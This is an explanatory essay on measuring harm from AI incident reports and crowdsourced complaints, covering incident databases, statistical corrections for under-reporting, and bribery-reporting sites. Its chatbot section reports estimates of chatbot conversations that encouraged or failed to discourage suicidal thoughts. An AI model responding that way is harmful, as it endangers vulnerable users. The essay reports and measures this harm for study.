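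Repeated failures of the same product can also be hard to tell apart, because public reports often lack the necessary technical details. For example, one entry covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another entry covers claims of election fraud that YouTube reportedly recommended mostly to people who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly harmed, but the editors included it as a harm to society. Paeth and colleagues say that incidents of this kind are the hardest to analyse and compare.

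In many other cases the facts are missing, sometimes even from the company's own records. Sometimes nobody can tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even if reporting becomes compulsory, and recommend recording how certain each fact is.

All this makes an incident a poor unit of measurement. In the database's total, the failed call to the Ferrari executive counts as much as the Dutch scandal. The 2026 guide lets editors create one record for a whole campaign, such as a disinformation operation, and separate records for notable events within it. This makes individual events easier to find, but anyone who adds up the records will count some harms twice.

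### Which harms get in

Both databases depend on the press, so they favour the same kinds of harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to be included if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, such as a fatal self-driving car crash, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to be heard. Cases of algorithmic bias revealed by lawsuits have a moderate chance. Slow, subtle harms spread over many people are the least likely to appear, especially in poor or remote places where nobody keeps records.

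The AI Incident Database's rules widen the gap in coverage of diffuse harms. A statistical study that identifies no specific event counts only as an issue, not an incident, yet for many of these harms a statistical disparity is the only evidence there will ever be. Under the guide, editors should search local and non-English sources when they can, but this won't uncover a harm that no journalist has noticed.

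Press attention also affects what counts as an incident. Ledford found 600 entries in the OECD's monitor that listed US workers as affected between January 2023 and August 2024. The monitor had labelled 35 per cent of them as future threats, compared with 25 per cent of its entries overall. A policymaker who took the 600 as a count of harm to workers would include more than 200 stories about things that had not happened yet. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and is careful to describe the shifts between them as changes in media coverage.

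### 1,331 incidents and no child's own account

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) analyses 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 had suffered harm or plausibly been at risk of it. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of these (86 per cent), AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47, so the results mostly reflect what the OECD monitor's software picks up.

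Sexualised images and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total, while 79 incidents involved addiction or compulsive use. In a typical sexualisation case, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app in 2023 to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding from these counts that sexualisation is the more common harm. Police can investigate fake nudes at a school and newspapers can report them, but a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot develops in private and may never lead to an identifiable event.

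All 1,331 records came through intermediaries, such as journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none contains a child's own account. Jiao and colleagues rightly treat this as a serious gap in the evidence. A child could explain why a chatbot was hard to stop using or why they told nobody about it, and a news story written after a tragedy will often lack both explanations.

The causes of the incidents are also uncertain. Two researchers coded each incident independently. On a sample of 150, their agreement about what had gone wrong was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. Agreement about the type of harm was slightly higher, at 0.73.

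### News events and users' experiences

These catalogues contain news events, but an official who oversees one chatbot needs to know what its users experience. Sorting the incidents by company doesn't solve this. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may only mean that a company sells many products, or that editors have applied the company's tag generously. A product can also change completely while keeping its name, so an incident from 2022 may reveal little about the version in use in 2026.

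Mengesha and colleagues accept that the databases capture only a fraction of all harm, but argue that they still provide a lower bound. If the records show six people harmed, the true number is at least six, provided the records are accurate and have no duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues think so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates will usually fall below the true total. This is convincing for harmful chatbot conversations, which they estimate in the millions from company data, but less so for deaths in robotaxi crashes. The press probably covers those deaths almost completely, so a few duplicates could push the count above the real number.

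The databases also offer detail, which is a stronger argument for them. The record of the handcuffed student shows that the detector made an ordinary mistake, which became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A school with the same detector could add that check straight away, without knowing how often such mistakes happen.

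## What a count of reports can measure

Reports about an AI system can rise for three reasons, which the formula from the first section separates:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the number of harmful events per use. The formula gives only an expected count because chance affects the actual one. If the expected count is 100, the actual count will usually be between 80 and 120.

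Suppose reports about a chatbot double in a year while its use triples and the reporting rate rises by a fifth. The harm rate is then 2 ÷ (3 × 1.2), or about 0.56 of its old level. With invented figures:

| | Year one | Year two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 12% |
| Harmful events (reports ÷ reporting rate) | 1,000 | 1,667 |
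| Harmful events per million uses | 1,000 | 556 |

Each use has become safer, although total harm has risen by two-thirds.

An overseer usually knows the number of reports, sometimes knows the amount of use and almost never knows the reporting rate. Without the reporting rate, the overseer can't tell from the 200 reports whether harm rose or fell. If the rate had fallen to 5 per cent, there would have been 4,000 harmful events in the second year, and the risk per use would have risen by a third. If it had risen to 30 per cent, there would have been only 667 events, and both total harm and the risk per use would have fallen. Researchers who study city complaints have the same problem and have found several ways to estimate what people don't report.

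### Counting repeat reports

When a street tree drops a large branch, several people may report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses these repeat reports to estimate how long the branch lay there before anyone reported it. Once the first report shows that the branch is there, the later ones show how often people report it.

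The method assumes that people report independently of each other and at a steady average rate of λ reports a day. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. It has no memory, so at any moment the average wait for the next report is 1/λ days, however long the branch has been there. The wait before the first report, which nobody can observe, therefore has the same average length as the waits after it. The estimate of the rate is:

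λ = repeat reports ÷ days between the first report and the end of observation

Suppose inspectors reach three fallen branches 4, 6 and 10 days after the first report, and in that time the branches get 2, 1 and 2 more reports. That makes 5 repeat reports over a total of 20 days, or 0.25 a day, so the average delay before a first report is 4 days. The same rate gives the share of branches that nobody reports. If a neighbour clears a branch away after 10 days, the chance that nobody has reported it by then is e^(−0.25 × 10), or about 8 per cent.

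Estimates of the reporting rate depend heavily on when observation stops. In a simulation where the true rate was 2 reports a day, Liu and colleagues estimated this rate correctly when they observed each incident until it was resolved. When they stopped at the last report, which leaves out the final days without reports, they got about 9. In the same simulation, the number of reported incidents per day was a badly misleading measure of reporting. It rose from 1.2 to 6.0 as incidents became more common, although people's readiness to report never changed.

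The real data were 223,416 requests about street trees that New York's parks department received between 2017 and 2020. Staff had marked which requests concerned the same problem, but only for the 63 per cent that led to an inspection. After removing the rest, along with repeat calls that they could trace to the same person, the researchers had 81,638 incidents. They then estimated how the reporting rate varied with the type of problem, the condition of the tree, the inspector's risk score and the borough. For a hazardous tree in poor condition with the highest risk score in Manhattan, the average delay is:

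1 ÷ e^(−3.229 + 1.418 + 0.438 + 2.53 × 0.240) ≈ 2.2 days

The first number is the baseline, the second is the effect of a hazard, the third is the effect of being in Manhattan, and the last is the effect of a risk score 2.53 standard deviations above average. In Queens, the same tree would wait 4.3 days.

These delays also depend on the model treating 66 per cent of incidents as unable to get a repeat report, perhaps because an official had marked the tree as already reported. The model does this because far more incidents had no repeat report than a steady reporting rate would produce. Liu and colleagues describe the results of a simpler model without this assumption as similar, and both models show people reporting hazards much faster than other problems. But the same calculation with the simpler model's figures gives about 12 days in both Manhattan and Queens, so the gap between them almost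 disappears.

Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around noon on 4 August 2020, and the department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because the researchers knew roughly when the damage had happened, they could check the predicted delays against real ones over the next ten days. The correlation was only 0.20 for individual incidents, but it was 0.88 for the averages of thirty groups of incidents. The average delays were also close to the predictions, which gives some support to the model with the shorter delays. However, people probably report faster after a storm, when the city is asking them to.

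The method can't show whether a neighbourhood reports quickly because its residents are conscientious or because more people walk past the problem. Population density had one of the strongest links with the reporting rate. The method also works poorly for problems inside a home, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other, so one call may make the others unnecessary.

### Inferring unreported heating failures

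In New York, for example, inspectors mostly check a building's heating after a tenant complains, so the city has little information about heating failures in buildings where no one complains. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many of those buildings had failures, using 1,636,248 complaints about heating and hot water from 2010 to 2018.

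Their model has two parts. One estimates the chance that a building has a failure during a winter from its age, depth, basement, boiler and other physical features. The other estimates the chance, p, that a single household calls if there is a failure, from features of the neighbourhood such as rents, ages and languages. In a building with u flats, the chance of at least one call is:

1 − (1 − p)^u

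For example, if each household has a 5 per cent chance of calling about a failure, a failure in a building with 4 flats has a 19 per cent chance of producing a call. In a building with 50 flats, the chance is 92 per cent. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence that nothing has failed in the large building. If both buildings start with a 30 per cent chance of a failure and nobody calls, that chance falls to 26 per cent in the small building and 3 per cent in the large one.

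The researchers don't know these chances in advance, so the software starts with a guess. For each building with no reports, it calculates the chance that a failure occurred. It then uses the results to improve its estimates of both parts of the model, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The model estimated a high chance of unreported heating failures in a Staten Island block of three buildings and 265 flats, all restricted to elderly residents. The buildings had the physical features of places where heating fails, but residents had made only 12 calls in eight winters. The block is a useful place to send an inspector, but Boxer and colleagues had no inspections of buildings with few or no calls to check their estimates against.

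The model can separate failures from reporting only by assuming that physical features affect failures and neighbourhood features affect calls. That assumption is doubtful, because landlords in one neighbourhood may neglect their boilers more than a building's age would suggest. The model would then attribute the extra calls to a greater readiness to complain. This may be why, in the model's estimates, households in areas with more Black residents were more likely to report a failure, whereas in Kansas City such areas made fewer street complaints than expected. Boxer and colleagues call the finding inconclusive, noting that these areas have more large buildings and probably more serious heating problems.

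They also made a simpler comparison using only buildings where someone had called. They estimated how long each failure lasted from the date of the first call and the date the city resolved it, then compared calls per flat per day among buildings of similar size with failures of similar length. Both methods showed less reporting in areas with more elderly people, more children and more speakers of Asian languages with limited English. The results differed for areas with many Spanish speakers with limited English, where the simpler comparison showed less reporting and the model showed more.

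The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both use the same complaint records and assume that every call reflects a real failure. Checking the estimates would require inspecting buildings chosen at random.

### Checking complaints against the streets

According to SSRC's *How to Navigate the Data Deluge*, Boston's 311 line receives more than 500 reports a day, which together could show where neighbourhoods are deteriorating. But a street with many complaints may simply have attentive residents. Boston researchers went out to check conditions for themselves.

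To measure attentiveness separately, *Ecometrics in the Age of Big Data* (O'Brien, Sampson and Winship, 2015) used two sources that didn't depend on complaints: 244 broken street lights found across the city and an official assessment of every pavement. If two neighbourhoods have equally bad pavements but one complains twice as much, the difference is in reporting. The researchers combined these checks with signs of attentiveness in the complaint records, such as how many registered users reported problems in public places.

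They then used the results to adjust more than 300,000 complaints from 2011 and 2012 and produce neighbourhood measures of private neglect, such as poor housing, and of damage to public places, such as graffiti. O'Brien and Sampson (2015) later used this kind of measure to study whether disorder contributes to a neighbourhood's decline. Without the adjustment, an apparent effect of disorder could have been due to residents complaining more.

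This is the most convincing of the three corrections because it uses evidence from outside the complaint system. But a correction based on one problem may not apply to another. Someone who reports a broken street light may be afraid to report a landlord for bedbugs. The correction also relies on only 244 street lights across a whole city, which leaves few in any one neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks cover one type of problem in one period, so a city would need new inspections for each kind of complaint.

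### Text messages after the Haiti earthquake

Even if every harm were reported, a count could mislead someone who ignores exposure. This problem was at issue in a dispute over text messages sent after the earthquake that struck Haiti on 12 January 2010. Survivors could text their location and needs to a free number, and volunteers translated the messages and placed them on an online map using Ushahidi, a platform for collecting crisis reports. Both sides agreed that the messages helped people get aid, but they disagreed about whether the pattern on the map also showed where buildings had collapsed.

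Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann (2012), in *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs*, compared 1,645 messages from Port-au-Prince with a survey of 161,281 buildings, 33,796 of them very heavily damaged or destroyed. They found many more of these ruined buildings within a given distance of a typical message than they would expect if the locations of messages and ruined buildings were unrelated. They concluded that messages could be an early indicator of damage, which would be valuable because the survey, made from aerial photographs, had taken more than 600 experts two months.

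iRevolutions' *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* (2010) had already publicised the finding. Patrick Meier of Ushahidi said that the messages could predict damage "with surprisingly high accuracy".

But both messages and ruins are more common where there are more buildings. Suppose one district has 1,000 buildings, of which 200 collapse, and another has 200 buildings, of which 60 collapse. If people send two messages for every hundred buildings, the first district sends 20 and the second sends 4. The district with more messages does have more ruins, but we could have picked the same district from a map made before the earthquake. The message counts also don't show that the second district was harder hit, with 30 per cent of its buildings down compared with 20 per cent in the first.

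Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011) tested this objection on the Haitian data in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*. Once they accounted for the number of buildings, the messages barely improved predictions of where the damage was. Places with more messages even tended to have slightly less damage than their number of buildings would predict. Most messages asked for food, water or medical help, and people may have left ruined streets before texting. Very few messages came from the heavily damaged neighbourhood of Saint Antoine.

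Lum had to guess the boundaries of the original study area, so the reanalysis used slightly different totals of 1,651 messages and 33,153 damaged buildings. These differences are unlikely to explain the result. Corbane and colleagues also compared the damage survey with inspections on the ground and found that it had graded only 61 per cent of buildings correctly.

Jon Gosier of Ushahidi replied that nobody had relied on the messages alone and that they were a useful addition to other data. This is a fair defence of the map as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection. Ball and colleagues were right that the messages added nothing to this particular prediction. A single message saying that someone was trapped at a certain address was still worth acting on.

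The problem gets worse when someone is trying to prevent reports. *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* (2011), from the human rights technology group Benetech, warns that a map of violence based on text messages would show where the perpetrators couldn't stop people from texting, so the most dangerous areas might look peaceful.

### Chatbots and self-harm

A map of chatbot incidents would have the same flaw as the message map, because it would mostly show where people use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues have developed a framework for AI that estimates harm and exposure separately. An analyst starts with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful events to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the change in harm and in exposure between two periods, and puts the result into one of four categories:

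| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to show which way either one is moving, the result is "unclassifiable".

The main example concerns US users who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database has 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which suggests a sixfold increase. When a language model estimated how many harmful events each entry described, the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of this increase came from two general entries, one of them about OpenAI's own figures for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

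The researchers therefore estimated the number of conversations from other sources, in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbots fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. Allowing for the others gives about 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start and 243 million at the end.
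3. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gives the number of conversations at risk.
4. OpenAI also published figures on how often its models gave undesired responses. From these, the researchers estimated a share of 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

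| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half, which Mengesha and colleagues classify as "mitigating". Their paper prints the final ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. The correct calculation is 1.7/3, which gives about 0.57 with these rounded figures.

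The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is probably too high. OpenAI measured undesired responses in "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the researchers applied the results to all conversations at risk. Chatbots presumably do better in easier ones. The trend is less affected if responses improved at a similar pace in challenging and easier conversations.

The trend depends more on the assumption that every chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. Google, for example, had published no comparable figures for Gemini. If ChatGPT improved as described but every other chatbot stayed at 60 per cent, there would have been roughly 5.3 million harmful conversations in 2025, or 44 per cent of those at risk. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by about a quarter instead of almost half.

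Errors in the number of users have little effect on this result. The researchers estimated harmful conversations by multiplying conversations at risk by the undesired share, so overestimating users by the same proportion throughout would inflate both totals equally and leave the harmful share unchanged. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own products.

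To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within roughly these ranges. With these settings, harm per conversation fell in about 82 per cent of draws and rose in about 14 per cent. They used the difference, about 68 per cent, as the total weight for the four categories and treated the rest as unclassifiable. The final weights were 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 9.8 per cent for escalating and 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable.

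The 58.6 per cent is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer. It also depends on error ranges that the researchers estimated only roughly. The method samples harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other.

Comparing whole years also hides what happened within 2025. In a rough monthly calculation from the same inputs, harmful conversations fell from about 650,000 in July to 110,000 in October, because the undesired share fell from 60 to 8 per cent. If those inputs are right, total harm was falling quickly by the end of 2025, even though the annual comparison shows an increase. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

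The framework's result is more certain where the law requires reports. US companies must report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles. They reported 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 distance is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, which the researchers put midway between 49 and 68 per cent. Across that range, the 2025 rate is between 4.4 and 7.5, below the 2024 rate. The framework gives the mitigating category a weight of 91 per cent, mainly because compulsory reporting makes the number of crashes much less uncertain.

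### Which corrections would work for AI

For harms that victims notice, the simplest correction is to divide the number of complaints by a reporting rate from a survey. Mengesha and colleagues do this for cryptocurrency investment scams, a type of fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. If 4.8 per cent of victims complain, as Anderson found for consumer fraud in general, there were roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

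These totals are very rough. Anderson's last survey was in 2017, and the 4.8 per cent covers complaints to many bodies besides the FBI. Using the same rate for both years also assumes that people's readiness to report didn't change. A yearly survey asking victims whether and where they reported the scam, and whether AI seemed to be involved, would supply much of the missing data. It would not measure how many scam attempts people face, so the harm rate would remain unknown.

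Repeat reports could work for AI failures in public places. If a robotaxi stops in the middle of a junction, several strangers may report it, and the operator's log shows when it stopped and when it moved again. A city that logged every call and had access to those records could measure reporting delays directly. The news articles in the AI Incident Database aren't independent reports, because outlets often pick up stories from one another, and the number of articles mainly reflects how interesting the story was. Private conversations with a chatbot usually have no other witness who could report a failure.

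The approach used for heating failures would suit automated decisions about loans or benefits. An analyst could estimate how often a system makes mistakes from tests of the software and the kinds of cases it handles, then look for places with many expected mistakes and few complaints. The analyst would need to know which organisations use the system and on how many people, but Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders rarely know how many decisions are automated. The analyst would also need to be confident that the tests reflect how the system performs in practice. Otherwise, local errors would look like differences in reporting, as neglected boilers could in New York.

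AI companies are in the best position to use the Boston method, because they hold both the conversations and the users' complaints. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 500 harmful ones, of which users had flagged 10. The reporting rate is 2 per cent, so if users flag 30,000 harmful conversations across the whole service, the estimated total is about 1.5 million harmful conversations. But with only 10 flagged conversations in the sample, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 3 million. A company would need a larger sample to narrow that range, especially if it wanted to compare age groups or languages.

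Such a review would also give a direct estimate of total harm, since 500 in 100,000 is 0.5 per cent of all conversations. User reports would then be most useful between reviews, when a sudden rise could show that something had changed. An outside overseer can't calculate the share of undesired responses that users report from OpenAI's figures on those responses alone, because it also needs to know how many of them users reported.

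## Anonymous, false and machine-written reports

The corrections for under-reporting assume that the reports people send are true. Boxer and colleagues, for example, treated every heating call in New York as a real failure. That is reasonable when a tenant gives the city an address, but riskier when the report is an anonymous post on a website. Yet many people will report something that is dangerous to report, such as a bribe they have paid, only if they can stay anonymous.

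### I Paid a Bribe

I Paid a Bribe started partly as a joke. *"I Paid a Bribe" uses crowdsourcing to track corruption in India* (Liebelson, 2018) is an early interview with T.R. Raghunandan, the former civil servant who ran the site. He said that people at Janaagraha had wanted to track the "market price of corruption". The site opened in August 2010 and took reports from people who had paid a bribe, people who had refused to pay, and people who had met an official who didn't ask for one.

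A report on Janaagraha's site gave the government department, the city and the size of the bribe, and reporters could add the story in their own words. *I paid a bribe* (Ryvkin, Serra and Tremewan, 2017) notes that the form did not ask which office had demanded the money. Reporters did not have to name themselves or the official. In *Fighting graft with ten commandments* (Raza, 2011), a Janaagraha product manager said that anonymity was the reason for the site's success and that Janaagraha wanted to avoid defamation cases.

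The site I Paid a Bribe had more than 14,300 reports by September 2011, according to Loh's *Q&A with Founder of 'I Paid a Bribe'* (2011), and more than 47,000 after five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ipaidbribe.com sees 1 crore hits in 5 years*. Some later totals, such as the 169,276 in Participedia's *I Paid a Bribe*, are much larger but misleading. Of the 198,060 total in September 2018, 155,223 were entries from a "bribe hotline" and only 42,837 belonged to the three original categories. That is fewer than the 47,000 of three years earlier, so the site must have changed how it counted.

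*I Paid A Bribe* (Kubbe, Palifka and Alsbirk, 2025) examined what officials and researchers could learn from the reports. People can post on the site soon after paying a bribe, whereas survey respondents have to remember bribes from long ago. The reports also contain details that surveys usually miss, including the type of corruption, the amount, the region and the service involved. Kubbe and colleagues argue that these details could help governments target corruption where people report it most.

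The places with the most reports may not be the places with the most corruption. Raghunandan told Loh that only 6 per cent of Indians could reach the site. The number of reports also jumped whenever the press covered it. The ranking of departments depends on the measure used. The police had the most reports, but most of those bribes were under 1,000 rupees. The department that registers property and other documents took much larger sums.

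Comparing the size of typical bribes is a better use of the data because it doesn't require a complete count. Borooah (2011), in *Corruption in India*, compared the bribes people in several cities had paid for the police check required for a passport. They were largest in New Delhi and smallest in Ahmedabad. Such a comparison could still mislead if people in one city post only their most outrageous bribes.

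### Did the reports change anything?

In January 2011 Janaagraha presented its findings to 60 officials of Bangalore's transport department. The transport commissioner, Bhaskar Rao, asked for details of the reports about the department and then sent notices to 20 senior officers, requiring each to explain why they should not face discipline. The department also redesigned its website to make its procedures clearer. The people who filed the reports did not have to identify themselves, because the commissioner could already question staff and only needed to know where to look.

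Punishing an official for a particular bribe required much more. A customs officer at Bengaluru airport demanded a bribe from Manik Taneja, who was bringing home a kayak from the United States. Taneja withdrew the money from a cash machine, paid, and posted the story the next day. According to Kannaiah (2016), in *I Paid A Bribe*, a newspaper reporter saw the post, got Taneja's details from Janaagraha and put the story on the front page. Security cameras had recorded the argument, and the withdrawal receipt supported Taneja's account. Customs suspended the officer only after 18 months and 15 visits to the airport office.

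In another case, an official asked a student for 2,000 rupees in return for a registration receipt and eventually accepted 350. The authorities blacklisted the official after the student complained on the site. McKenzie (2013) reports this case along with a warning from Sunil Abraham, founder of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, that the site would have to "close the loop" by working with law enforcement, which is impossible with some anonymous reports.

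These cases show that a post can start an investigation, but they are weak evidence that the site reduced bribery. Kannaiah, who edited the site, admits that Taneja's success was unusual. DemocracySpot's *I Paid a Bribe. So What?* says it was unclear how sites like this were meant to reduce corruption. Such sites might shame governments into acting, frighten officials or mobilise the public, and each would need a different strategy and test. In a comment on that post, Tom Steinberg suggested building the site around getting the bribe money back, which would have given victims a much stronger reason to report.

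Nobody can now measure the site's effect reliably. As Ryvkin and colleagues point out, it opened across the whole country at once, leaving no region without it for comparison, and there were no good measures of bribery before and after.

Such sites are also hard to run. Raghunandan told ThePrint, in *Anti-corruption site bribes.fyi shuts down forever, says will delete all data* (2026), that funders withdrew because they wanted something more journalistic, while he was using the reports to change government procedures. The same article describes the closure of bribes.fyi, which an engineering student launched in July 2026. The site had collected 616 reports from 251 cities by mid-August, according to Business Today's *Asked for a bribe at a government office* (2026). It went offline on 18 August, and its founder appealed for a lawyer or accountant. Within days it had closed permanently as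 a precaution against misuse, with a promise to delete its data.

### Why the Chinese copies failed

At least eight Chinese versions of I Paid a Bribe opened over a few days in June 2011. China Daily's *'I-paid-a-bribe' sites put payoffs online* (2011) reports that they told users not to identify the people they had bribed, apparently to avoid legal disputes. One drew 200,000 visitors in two weeks. Censors then blocked it, and its creator closed it for fear of the authorities, according to Index on Censorship's *China*. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Take Two* reports that most of the sites lasted less than a month and none lasted half a year.

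In *Authoritarian Restraints on Online Activism Revisited*, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues that censorship only partly explains why the Chinese sites failed. They were already in trouble before the government shut them. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Social Media and Anticorruption Reform* (2014), which summarises Ang's research, they had no central organisation, professional managers or lasting source of money. They mostly gave people somewhere to vent, whereas Janaagraha turned its reports into proposals and took them to officials. Ang argues more broadly that an authoritarian state also weakens activism indirectly, by leaving citizens with little experience of organising themselves.

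One reader of the blog replied that the sites disappeared because the government wanted them gone. This explains the closures more convincingly, since a few weeks is very little time for poor management to shut down a popular website. But the two explanations overlap. At least four of the sites were officially closed because they had not registered with the industry ministry, according to Governance Now's *Chinese govt shuts down anti-graft websites* (2011). An established organisation would probably have known to register, although the ministry might have refused its application.

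The Chinese government did want the information. In late 2013 the Communist Party's disciplinary body opened its own reporting website, and in 2015 it added a phone app that accepted photos and videos. These reports went straight to people with the power to punish, but the public could no longer see what others had reported or whether anyone had acted.

### A laboratory test of the design

Ryvkin and colleagues tested whether a different design could have reduced bribes. They recruited 336 students at Florida State University for 24 sessions. In each session, seven students played officials and seven played citizens who needed a licence. An official could demand a bribe of up to 50 units of experimental money, worth about $3.30, on top of the licence fee. A citizen could pay the official or spend 5 units to try another office. Sessions normally lasted ten rounds, and students kept their earnings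 from one round.

Some sessions had no way to share information. The others had a public board where people could anonymously post the bribes they had faced. The researchers varied whether posts named the office and whether officials could post too. In the version closest to I Paid a Bribe, anyone could post, including officials, but posts did not name the office.

| Design | Average bribe demanded | Average bribe paid | False posts by citizens | False posts by officials |
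| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No board | 11.80 | 9.12 | | |
| Anyone posts, amount only | 10.17 | 7.40 | 12.2% | 92.7% |
| Anyone posts, amount and office | 10.39 | 7.31 | 4.5% | 54.4% |
| Only citizens post, amount and office | 7.54 | 4.95 | 5.8% | |

Only the last design clearly reduced the bribes officials demanded, cutting them by 36 per cent. The smaller falls under the other two could be due to chance. An earlier working paper, also titled *I paid a bribe* (Ryvkin, Serra and Tremewan, 2015), reported that the presence of a reporting platform significantly reduced bribe demands. The published version, which is the one to rely on, says that a platform like I Paid a Bribe may not be enough.

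Naming the office made little difference while officials could post. They posted more often than citizens did, and they lied about their own bribes and about other offices. Based on the average number of posts by each group, about 44 per cent of the posts on the board were false when posts named the office, and about 69 per cent when they didn't. Citizens looking for an office that charged low bribes couldn't tell which posts were true.

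Citizens were mostly honest, but their posts slightly overstated the size of bribes. The average bribe they posted was 1.77 units higher than the average that officials had demanded. Most of this gap remained when the researchers excluded citizens who had lied, probably because people were more willing to post about large bribes. Even a board with no false posts would therefore overstate the typical bribe.

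The experiment did not test a board where only citizens post and the office stays hidden, so it can't show whether excluding officials would have been enough. The students playing officials also had little else to do while they waited, which may have encouraged them to post, although the researchers note that these students posted more when lying about a named office could benefit them. The successful design also depends on citizens being able to choose between offices. A citizen who can go to six other offices can punish a greedy official by leaving, but someone who needs a police certificate usually has only one police station to go to.

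### Keeping reporters safe and still reachable

Janaagraha would probably have lost most of its reporters if it had required their names. In 2017 it ran workshops on resisting bribery at four Indian colleges and surveyed 754 students before and after. Participedia reports that the share who would refuse to pay a bribe rose from 22 to 47 per cent, but the share willing to file a complaint under their own name rose only from 19 to 23 per cent.

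But an investigator who can't contact an anonymous reporter can't ask for a missing date or find out whether the problem continued. I Paid a Bribe eventually dropped its rule that every reporter had to stay anonymous. By late 2012, according to The Engine Room, people who chose to identify themselves could pass their reports to the Central Vigilance Commission, a government anti-corruption body.

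Report Corruption, a site that Transparency International ran in Macedonia, required reporters to prove who they were. Its staff could then take up cases on their behalf, and posted updates in comments under each report. The site received 160 reports in 2012. That would be disappointing for a channel meant to spot patterns across many reports, but it suited an organisation that meant to pursue each case.

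One compromise is for the channel to check reporters' identities but keep them secret from the public and the accused. Deepak Sivakumar, who runs a bribery-reporting site in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, is developing such a system, according to ThePrint's *A Wipro techie runs Tamil Nadu's anti-bribe platform Makkal Saatchi* (2026). Reporters have to trust the channel not to leak their names or hand them over under pressure, and they have little reason to trust a small website run by one person.

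Case numbers let investigators ask follow-up questions without storing reporters' names. The website gives each reporter a random number and password, which they use to log in later and answer questions. If someone reports that an AI hiring tool rejected them because of their age, an investigator could ask for the job title and application date without learning the person's name. This works only if the reporter comes back, and the answers may still identify them if few people applied for the job.

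Journalists and lawyers can also act as intermediaries between people who report harm and the public. The newspaper journalist who followed up Taneja's post found out who he was, and Taneja then had to face the customs office openly. A lawyer can often test a client's evidence before anyone else learns the client's name. But this takes hours of skilled work for each case, so it suits a few serious harms better than thousands of minor complaints.

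The laboratory result suggests restricting posts to people who have used the service. A bribery site could ask for the official receipt for a licence fee, and a chatbot company can put its report button inside the conversation, which shows that the reporter used the chatbot. Neither step requires publishing a name. A rejected tenant has no account with the company that scored them, but could give a reference number from the rejection letter instead. Restricting access too tightly would exclude relatives and other witnesses, who are sometimes the only people able to report.

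### When most reports are wrong

Transparency International's staff in Macedonia examined all 160 reports they received in 2012 and verified 81. Some of the other 79 may also have been true, since a bribe may leave no evidence. Staff had to examine about two reports for each one they could use.

The work grows quickly as the share of true reports falls. Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports, 50 of them true, and a reviewer needs half an hour for each. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or 10 hours for every true report. A quick screening test might help. If it keeps 90 per cent of true reports and wrongly keeps 10 per cent of false ones, reviewers see:

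- true reports: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- false reports: 950 × 0.1 = 95

Almost a third of the reports that reach reviewers are now true, although the test wrongly rejects five true ones. If false reports increase tenfold and the number of true ones stays the same, a test with the same accuracy lets through 45 true reports and 950 false ones, so fewer than 5 per cent of those are true. Reviewers would again need about 500 hours, and they might start closing reports too quickly.

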